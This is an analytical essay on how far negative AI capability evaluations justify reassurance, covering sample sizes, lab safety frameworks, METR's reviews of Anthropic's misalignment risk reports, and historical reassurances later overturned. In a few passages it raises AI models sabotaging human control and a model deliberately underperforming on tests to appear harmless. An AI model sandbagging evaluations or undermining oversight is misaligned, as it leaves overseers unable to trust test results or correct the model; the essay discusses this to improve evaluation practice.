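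They also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities and the team tests each at the 5% significance level, the team has a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance level by ten, which raises the number of consecutive failures needed to rule out a 5% success rate from 59 to 104 for each capability.

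A company needs this correction if it acts on each clearance separately, for instance by dropping one safeguard at a time. It doesn't need the correction if it claims only that the model has none of the ten capabilities. A single capability at the threshold would make that claim false, but the test for that capability has only a 5% chance of missing it.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi compared studies' sizes with the thresholds their policy claims implied, and found that several well-known negative findings rested on too little data. Readers can often make the same comparison. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, the result rules out only success rates above 14%, which is a poor basis for saying that the model can't do the task.

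### Why 300 attempts may be worth only ten

Attempts by one model are rarely independent, because they share trained parameters and usually tools, prompts and a time limit. If a fault in the test software stops the model from running code, 299 failures are no more informative than one.

Testers often repeat a small set of tasks. Suppose they make 300 attempts by trying ten tasks 30 times each. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repeats add no information, so the team has only ten observations. Ten failures rule out only that the model can do more than about 26% of such tasks.

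Real models are usually less consistent than that. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped data, which also works here:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With a correlation of 0.3, the 300 attempts give as much information as about 31 independent ones. They would rule out success rates above about 9%, rather than the 1% suggested by treating all 300 as independent.

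Adding new tasks therefore helps more than adding attempts, and a second team with its own tools and prompts may help even more. Even then, the calculation covers only tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on other questions from the same set, but real-world tasks don't come from such a set.

### Who has to prove what?

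Suppose a company's limit is a 5% success rate on a dangerous task, and its model fails all 20 trials. These results are consistent with a success rate of up to 14%, so the company must add safeguards if its rule requires them unless it can rule the danger out. If the rule requires safeguards only once the company finds the danger, it can release the model without them. Only the first rule gives the company a reason to run a larger test, because under the second a small test that finds nothing is enough for release.

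In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds before releasing it under ordinary safeguards. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied stronger safeguards. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, was below the threshold and did not need them.

Requiring a safety margin makes sense because people can improve a model after its release. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But it warns that later additions, such as better software around a model, are hard to rule out, so a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't cause a catastrophe needs a large margin.

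Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, now recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. The burden of proof is still on the developer, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendation if other developers do not. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

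Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons, so a negative finding on one new model would not allow it to weaken its filters. A negative finding counts for more with AI systems that might sabotage human control, because Anthropic expects that the safety argument for them may at first depend heavily on what the models can't do.

Anthropic has set its thresholds in advance, but it also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. Its most specific threshold concerns automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

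OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its High level, and during development as well for one that reaches Critical. A finding that a model falls short of High therefore permits release without these safeguards. OpenAI has been more cautious in practice, as when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

OpenAI took a similar approach to hacking in 2026. On 18 August, it strengthened its security and monitoring in response to preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Two weeks later, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

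Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless the company acts. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes an alert threshold just below each critical level, which indicates that a model may reach that level soon, possibly before the next planned assessment. It also reports that the April 2026 edition added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm, with proportionate safeguards. A finding that a model is below the critical level for biology therefore doesn't rule out the need for safeguards, because the model may still have reached the tracked level.

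All three companies have also fixed at least some of the baselines against which they measure a model's help. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High level in biology, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. Fixed baselines are important because small improvements can add up. If a company compared each model only with the one before, ten successive improvements of 10% would multiply novices' success by 2.6, yet no single comparison would show anything close to a doubling.

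Setting risk thresholds is no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If a policy requires a strong argument, someone has to judge whether the argument is strong. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes.

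Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore depends largely on a negative capability finding that may not hold for a more capable model.

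METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR has reached similarly mixed conclusions about automated research. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company hasn't said which test decides this.

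Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements. When METR published its wider *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic says it wants outside reviews to carry significant weight, though its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

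### Do the published results support the companies' conclusions?

Writing about the models of mid-2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies published test scores and declared their models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. It still classed the model as below High, without explaining what score would have changed that classification. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing any of them with human performance.

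The companies also changed how they used their tests. Anthropic had said of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that LAB-Bench had become too easy for its scores to rule anything out. For the Claude 4 models, it reported scores below its threshold on the same benchmark without mentioning the earlier statement. A company can reasonably replace a test that has become too easy, but preregistration should prevent it from relying on that test again when the score happens to be reassuring.

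Poor elicitation makes this worse. Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one of its models on part of a benchmark for AI research, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic warned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between them was far larger than the 0.03 improvement Anthropic measured in its next model.

Defenders of the companies can reply that high scores on written tests don't amount to dangerous ability. The Active Site trial supports this reply, since novices with leading models completed the core tasks no more often than novices without the models. OpenAI's classification of o3 may well have been correct, but its published reasons couldn't have shown this, so readers couldn't tell whether the judgement was sound or lucky. UK AISI's template for such arguments would help because it combines the test results with an explanation of why the tests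 are sufficient.

In a comment on the post, Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much, but events in 2026 count against this. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra after testing its hacking ability, and Google gave only limited access to its most powerful model, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

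### Do companies move thresholds when it suits them?

A risk threshold does little to constrain a company that revises it just as its models reach it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical threshold. Anthropic also published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google has published four since May 2024.

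The most serious example is the change to Anthropic's promise to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now promises delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company cited competitive pressure as its reason for the change.

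The companies can fairly reply that they wrote the early thresholds when little was known about measuring these risks, and that following a bad threshold simply because it came first would be a mistake. Revisions have also added protection, as Google's tracked levels did. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which is hard to explain as a way of avoiding work. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

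These actions show that the companies sometimes do more than their rules require, but not that the rules would hold back a company that wanted to go ahead, which is the reason for having rules.

When a threshold is revised matters more than how often. The Active Site researchers lowered their virus target before they knew which group each result came from, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group. A company usually knows which model it is judging and wants to release it, so it needs a stricter rule. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. A better rule would be to judge any model already in testing against both the old and new thresholds and publish both results.

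### A rule for a funder

A funder can register a rule more easily than a company, because it can choose a modest response and reverse it later. The funder described earlier has $10 million a year and gives $3 million of it to biology. It puts the chance that AI gives novices dangerous help at 30%, and that threat accounts for half the weight it gives biology. Before the results of the next trials are released, it could publish the following rule.

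| Part of the rule | What the funder commits to |
|---|---|
| Bound | A study counts as negative if the 95% interval for AI's effect on novices' success lies entirely below a gain of 10 percentage points |
| Number of studies | Two, by different teams using different tasks |
| Size of the shift | Move $600,000 out of biology after the first negative study, and $900,000 in total after the second |
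| Positive result | Raise biology to $4.6 million if a study's interval lies entirely above zero |
| Expiry | Nine months after the last laboratory session: 31 March 2028 if the sessions end on 30 June 2027 |

The bound comes from Righetti's scenario, in which AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a dangerous virus. A result that is merely "not significant" doesn't count as negative, so nobody can trigger a cut by running a small trial. If a tenth of novices succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 190 people per group to have a 90% chance of meeting the bound.

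A very hard task would make the bound too easy to meet, because AI can't raise the completion rate by ten percentage points if nobody can finish the task even with help. So the funder should count a trial only if a pilot has shown that at least half of novices can complete the task with a human tutor.

The earlier formulas give the sizes of the shifts. The funder assumes a 40% chance that each study has a hidden flaw that would make a dangerous model look harmless, and that the two studies' flaws are unrelated. One negative study lowers the probability of danger from 30% to 15%, and a second lowers it to 7%. With logarithmic returns, the best budget for biology falls to about $2.4 million after the first negative study and $2.1 million after the second. A positive study would raise the probability to 89%, which justifies the increase to $4.6 million. If the interval includes both zero and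 ten points, the budget stays the same.

The expiry date assumes a 30% chance each year that the capability will arrive, which would raise the probability of danger from 7% to 29% in nine months, almost exactly where it started. New grants then return to the original $3 million a year unless another study has met the bound. The shift should end sooner if a new model passes a cheap check the funder named in advance, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA in the task that so many of the 2025 novices failed.

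Two trials of this size would probably cost more than the funding they would redirect, so the rule makes sense only for trials that companies, governments or larger funders pay for. The funder should also be able to override the rule, since no rule can cover every case. A funder that does so should publish its reasons and what the rule would have required.

The rule should not apply to the Active Site trial, because its result is already known. A funder who sets the bound at ten percentage points today knows that the trial would meet it, since the trial's interval ended at a gain of about 7 points.

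## How often have reassuring findings been overturned?

The funder's published rule was based on a 40% chance that a study has a hidden flaw, and earlier calculations used 20%. Both figures are guesses, so it would help to know how often reassuring findings in other fields have turned out to be wrong.

Nobody has counted how often reassuring findings are overturned across science as a whole. The closest count covers 222 new medicines in the United States. About a third later received a serious official safety warning or left the market, though only three left it. Famous reversals can't be used to estimate a rate, but they show how competent people came to reassure others wrongly.

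### Iraq: inspectors who saw only declared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to Thome (1992), a former member of the IAEA team that later searched Iraq, the facilities Iraq had declared there were mainly two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel and a storage facility. These areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

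On 27 November 1990 the IAEA announced that its inspectors had accounted for all the material under safeguards. A British minister repeated this in Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The finding gave the agency no reason to look elsewhere, and the agency had little power to do so. The Washington Institute explains that the IAEA could inspect only declared sites, and within them only the areas where a country had declared activities involving certain nuclear materials.

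After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found a secret weapons programme. Dimitri Perricos, who led the IAEA team, said Tuwaitha was "a very, very large center" and not just the three or four buildings inspectors had visited before. Iraq had buried equipment for enriching uranium, dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy. According to FAS, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors caught one convoy leaving by a back entrance. In November 1991 the same British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's earlier reports had shown no significant diversion, but that Iraq had got round the safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

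The 1990 statement may have been accurate about the material it covered, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about the rest of Iraq. A government with a secret programme has good reason to keep its declared material in order, so a clean inspection was almost as likely with a secret programme as without one (a likelihood ratio close to 1). More frequent visits to the same buildings would hardly have changed that.

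The IAEA believes that the broader powers it later gained would have allowed it to stop Iraq from developing most of its secret activities at Tuwaitha. South Africa, by contrast, declared in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them, then invited the IAEA to visit every site linked to the programme, according to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections of both countries. A clean result in South Africa was better evidence than one in Iraq, although inspectors still had to ask whether South Africa had left anything out.

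### BSE: a warning that ministers left out

In February 1989 a working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood reported to the British government on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. It concluded that the risk to humans "appears remote" and that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (1989).

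The working party had no direct evidence on whether BSE could infect people. It reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had apparently not harmed people who ate the meat. It warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if its assessment was wrong.

Ministers often repeated the conclusion without the warning. In April 1989 an MP asked whether the agriculture ministry had assessed the danger from infected cattle that didn't yet look ill. The minister gave no estimate for those cattle and replied only that, according to the Southwood report, BSE was most unlikely to have implications for human health (Hansard, 1989).

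The government did take precautions. It had already banned the feed it thought was spreading the disease, and it ordered all cattle with suspected BSE to be destroyed. In June 1989 it announced a ban on some cattle offal in human food, which the minister described in Hansard (1989) as "extreme prudence". But the view that the risk was remote remained the basis of policy until March 1996, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). That month the government announced that BSE was the most likely explanation for a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans.

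In *'Too secret...too late'*, Southwood blamed the ministry for secrecy, a late start and an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". His own committee was also partly responsible, because some of the caution had disappeared before ministers read its report. Farmers Weekly's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999) reports his admission that the committee had played down a possible risk from vaccines because it feared a stronger warning would make people refuse vaccination. Southwood also said a senior official had expressed to him the hope that the recommendations would not increase public spending, but the official disputed this.

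According to The Health Foundation's summary, the public inquiry found that the government had not lied, but that its campaign of reassurance was a mistake. A more accurate message was available from the start. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes early advice that there was no evidence people could catch the disease, "but we cannot say there is no risk". Calling a risk "remote" also gives little guidance on what to do, because a remote risk can still be worth preventing if the possible loss is large enough.

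### Opioids: a hospital result applied to long-term use

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it.

Four cases in 11,882 patients is about one in 3,000, and the 95% confidence interval stays below one in 1,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the low rate. But WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* notes that the patients had received the drugs during brief hospital stays. The letter didn't explain how staff had looked for addiction, or whether anyone had checked on the patients after they went home. It therefore provided almost no evidence about people who take opioids at home for months or years.

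Other writers used the letter as evidence about them anyway. In 2017 Leung, Juurlink and colleagues published an analysis of all 608 citations they could find. Inverse reports that 439 of these (72%) used the letter to support the safety of opioid prescriptions. In 491 (81%), the citing authors didn't mention that the patients were in hospital, according to The Washington Times (2017). Citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995.

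The researchers believe these citations contributed to North America's opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears of addiction. That is plausible, but a count of citations can't show how many prescriptions the letter influenced. Marketing for new painkillers could have increased both citations and prescriptions. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker treats the letter as one example of the faulty reasoning behind the crisis.

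Nobody has shown that Porter and Jick counted wrongly, but the claim that other people built on their count was wrong. The mistake is easy to repeat. Even Inverse's article about the misuse of the letter summarises it as a finding that patients with *chronic* pain are very unlikely to become addicted.

### Leaded petrol: two years of evidence for a slow poison

In 1923, American companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, which made engines more efficient. After workers who made and mixed the concentrated additive died of poisoning, the main producer suspended sales in May 1925. The Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, then appointed seven experts to judge whether the petrol was safe for the public. They had about seven months, because a conference had asked for their answer by January if possible.

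The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes a study, impressive for its time, in which investigators in Ohio examined 252 men. The group included 77 drivers and 57 garage and petrol workers exposed to leaded petrol, along with similar men who used ordinary petrol. The investigators also examined 61 men from factories with a known lead hazard, to check that their methods could detect lead poisoning. The doctors and laboratory staff didn't know which group each man belonged to.

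The drivers showed no more sign of absorbing lead than those who used ordinary petrol. The exposed garage workers showed slightly more. About 15% of them excreted lead above a given level, compared with over 80% of the factory workers. None of the 134 exposed men had clear symptoms of lead poisoning, while some of the factory workers did.

The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its use. It noted that the men had typically been exposed for only about two years, and warned that longer exposure might cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. It also warned that conditions could become very different if leaded petrol came into wide use, and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

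Even if its findings were accurate, the study didn't rule out considerable harm. Finding no cases among 134 men rules out only a rate above about 2.2%, and a rate of 2% would mean 20,000 cases for every million people exposed. The subjects were all adult men, so the study also couldn't detect harm to children, who are especially vulnerable to lead.

The US Public Health Service's *Report, Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959) called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies the first committee recommended. No state had adopted the proposed regulations either, apparently because the manufacturer's promise to follow them voluntarily had removed the pressure to legislate. Meanwhile, annual use of tetraethyl lead had grown from about a million pounds in 1926 to 510 million in 1956.

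The second committee said a conclusive answer was impossible without better medical data, and it again asked for long-term studies. It still accepted the industry's request to raise the maximum amount of lead by a third, with limits on how fast the average could rise, reasoning that the available data didn't indicate a significant increase in the danger to the public. After 33 years without the right measurements, the lack of such an indication was very weak evidence of safety.

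*Ethyl lead gas history* argues that scientific and legal challenges took fifty years to have any effect, partly because industry paid for much of the research. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the lead content of petrol cut by 60% to 65% to protect public health. It completed the phase-out in January 1996, almost exactly seventy years after the first committee signed its report (EPA, 1996).

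### Two reassuring findings that have held

In the 1970s biologists learned to move genes between species, and many feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set strict rules for such work. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues then tested the risk. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection.

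The mice that received bacteria carrying the viral DNA on plasmids did not become infected, although tiny amounts of the virus readily infect mice. In some other experiments, injected material containing joined copies of the viral DNA did cause infections, but far less easily than the virus. Critics took those infections as a warning, while the researchers concluded that putting the DNA into K-12 bacteria made it much less dangerous.

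The experiments helped the case for relaxing the rules, but they weren't the only reason. NIH issued looser rules in January 1979, two months before the main papers came out. In *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, NIH's director writes about the further step of exempting *E. coli* experiments from the rules. Biologists have used the K-12 strain constantly since then, and nobody has traced an outbreak to it.

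The polyoma result was strong because the researchers tested for infection under conditions that favored it. They chose a virus that infects its host very readily, gave it to that host by several routes, and knew their tests could detect an infection. The conclusion was also narrow, because it covered only one laboratory strain that survives poorly in the gut.

The second finding dates from the Second World War, when the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* has an account from Hans Bethe, who headed the atomic bomb project's theoretical division and helped examine the problem. He and his colleagues concluded that this could not happen, and the first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945.

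Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946. A nuclear reaction can spread through the atmosphere only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. They assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than seemed realistic, and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the one "disquieting feature" they noted, that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. But according to the passage in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching those temperatures would take bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned, and another physical effect would then increase the losses further.

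This is a different kind of evidence from a failed search. The physicists calculated an upper limit from how energy behaves, using assumptions that favoured disaster, and the limit doesn't change when someone builds a better bomb. They still called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. That was wise, given that in 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

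Good design alone doesn't separate the findings that held from those that failed. The leaded petrol study also had comparison groups, examiners who didn't know who was exposed, and a check that its methods worked. But that check, which relied on factory workers, showed only that the methods could detect heavy lead exposure. The study couldn't test whether they would detect slow harm from small doses, which was the relevant danger.

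### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Four of these six findings failed, but that doesn't mean two thirds of all reassuring findings do, because people write histories of reversals and rarely write about reassuring reports that were correct.

Suppose scientists produce 1,000 reassuring findings and 5% turn out to be wrong. If half of the wrong ones become famous but only one in a hundred of the correct ones does, a historian would know of 25 reversals and about 10 findings that held. Reversals would make up 72% of the findings the historian knew about. That share would be 34% if only 1% of all findings were wrong, and 96% if 30% were.

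Working backwards from a list of famous findings is just as unreliable, because nobody knows how much more likely wrong findings are to become famous than correct ones. If two thirds of the findings on the list were overturned, and wrong findings are 50 times as likely as correct ones to become famous, then about 4% of all findings are wrong. If they are only five times as likely, about 29% are wrong.

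Every case in the European Environment Agency's first collection of historical lessons, published in 2001, involved a real danger that governments had ignored. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

Lists of reversals also leave out wrong findings that nobody has exposed yet. In 1960 a historian would probably have counted the 1926 report on leaded petrol as a finding that had held. The calculation about the atmosphere could never have appeared on a list of reversals, because if it had been wrong, nobody would have survived to add it. The reason to trust it is therefore the physics, and its place among the successes is no evidence that physicists' reassurances about extinction are reliable.

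### Counting drugs instead of stories

A fair count requires following up every finding in a complete set. Downing and colleagues did this in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which covers every new drug and biological medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. Brennan (2017) gives the main figures in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. Of the 222 products, followed for a median of 11.7 years, 32% had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

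The rate of reversal is 32% (95% confidence interval roughly 26% to 38%) if any of these events counts as a reversal, and 1.4% (about 0.3% to 4%) if only withdrawal counts. Most of the drugs with new warnings remained useful, so doctors had learned more about their risks without concluding that approving them was a mistake.

The trials behind the approvals couldn't have found every problem. The Hospitalist reports that most had fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. A six-month trial of any size would miss harm that takes a year to appear.

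Safety events were more common among psychiatric drugs, biological medicines, drugs with accelerated approval and drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. Drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others. Perhaps the fast reviews were easy cases, and the late approvals were difficult ones that the FDA approved because of the deadline. The study shows only an association, so deadline pressure may not be the cause.

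### Counting false alarms

False alarms, the opposite error, also do harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tried to count them for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if it involved actual regulation and later evidence showed with high confidence that the feared risk did not exist.

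| How the review classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk had to be traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. The count supports the weaker conclusion that critics of regulation often choose bad examples. Four false alarms in 88 cases is 4.5%, but many of the other 84 cases don't show that an alarm was correct. Of the 32 cases the review classified as either a real risk or a false alarm, four (12.5%) were false alarms. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 out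 of 64, or 56%.

The definition also excludes some alarms that were plainly wrong. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. BSE is also on the list, because one critic had called the reaction to it excessive, though the review classified it as unsettled. The same episode can therefore appear as a failed reassurance in one history and an alleged false alarm in another.

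The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In early 1976, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million to produce the vaccine. About 40 million people received it, some of whom died or suffered as a result, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger. That would have preserved much of the option value, but officials feared that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long.

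### How far do these rates carry over to AI?

A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, so a side effect that doctors discover later was there all along. Similarly, later evidence on Iraq, BSE and opioids showed that the reassurance had been wrong or too broad from the beginning. Leaded petrol is a partial exception, since its use grew about 500-fold after the first study. Findings about AI can also be wrong or too broad from the beginning, but even a correct finding can become outdated when newer models are released.

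The drug figures are therefore useless for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will arrive. A 32% rate spread evenly over 11.7 years is about 3% a year, far below the 20% to 80% in the earlier examples of AI progress. Anyone who used 3% for AI would retest much too rarely.

The drug figures are a little more useful for judging the chance of a hidden flaw. The companies that ran the drug trials had to satisfy a regulator, and later evidence still led to serious new warnings for about a third of the products. The Active Site trial isn't obviously more complete than those trials were. But a new warning about a side effect is a much smaller reversal than the discovery that a model gives dangerous help. The drug figures are consistent with the range of 10% to 40% suggested earlier for a single trial of novices, but they can't narrow that range.

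Errors about AI may also take longer to discover. Millions of patients take a new drug, and their doctors report problems. Attempts to build a biological weapon are rare and secret, so a mistaken reassurance about what novices can do with AI could go unnoticed for years. A long period without a reversal would therefore be weaker evidence for a finding about AI than for one about a drug.

The types of error in these cases apply to AI better than the rates do. Iraq is the closest parallel when the subject of a test, or its owner, controls what the testers see. A model that deliberately underperformed would pass for the same reason Iraq did. METR's reviewers faced a milder version of this problem when they had to judge Anthropic's models from the company's internal report. The opioid letter is the better parallel for the Active Site trial, because people could easily cite a result about novices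 and mid-2025 models as evidence about experts or newer systems.

Nobody can yet reassure people about AI the way physicists did about the atmosphere, because no known method sets an upper limit on what a model can do. Testers can more easily imitate the polyoma experiments, by choosing conditions in which the danger should appear if it exists and checking that their test would detect it.

The Active Site trial lacked that check because it had no third group of novices working with an expert tutor. If tutored novices had completed the core tasks much more often, readers would know that the trial could detect effective help, and the AI group's result would be more reassuring. If they had also mostly failed, the tasks were probably too hard for anyone's help to make a measurable difference in eight weeks. A third group of the same size would have needed about 77 more people, compared with roughly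 730 more for the larger repeat described earlier.

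## How should labs, funders and researchers respond in practice?

Funders have reacted to negative findings about AI before. Official reports in 1966 and 1973 concluded that researchers had achieved much less than they promised. Both reports were largely right about the systems of their day, and after each one support stayed low for about a decade or longer. The reports concerned abilities that people wanted, so they are only a partial guide to findings about abilities that people fear.

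### Machine translation after 1966

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research on machine translation, mainly to read Russian documents. They asked a committee known as ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, whether the work was worth continuing. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

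Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, reviews the committee's evidence. A US Air Force unit took 109 days to translate documents by machine and have people correct the output, while outside contractors took at least 65. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected output as for a good human translation, so a human translator was cheaper once more than 20 people wanted a document. There was also no shortage of translators, since the government had no vacancies for them and more than 500 had registered for work around Washington.

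The committee didn't want all the research to stop. It proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more a year than the government had been spending on translation research, which the committee estimated at about $20 million over ten years and Hutchins at nearer $12 million or $13 million. But the report's closing recommendations left out computational linguistics. The proposal went into a covering letter instead, because reviewers feared that the report, "read in isolation", would end that funding too.

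Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and recalls that interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The collapse was less sudden than this suggests. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before the report came out, and Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions were still working on machine translation. A project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at Texas until 1975.

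Hutchins thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor and that basic research was needed. His main criticism is that it considered only what American scientists and agencies needed, and overlooked businesses that would want translation between many languages. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and the US government took two decades to begin catching up. The covering letter did little for the report's reputation. *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, a 2008 post on the blog Language Log, says its writer had forgotten that the report had a positive message until rereading it.

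The mistaken cut to machine translation funding in 1966 delayed a useful tool and, at least in the United States, slowed the work that might have proved the committee wrong. Cutting biosecurity research would not slow AI progress in the same way, because AI companies will keep improving their models whatever a foundation decides. If funders mistakenly cut that research after a negative finding about a feared capability, the danger would arrive just as soon and people would be less prepared for it.

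### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked in AI, to survey the field, and he spent two months on it. The council published his survey and several replies in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

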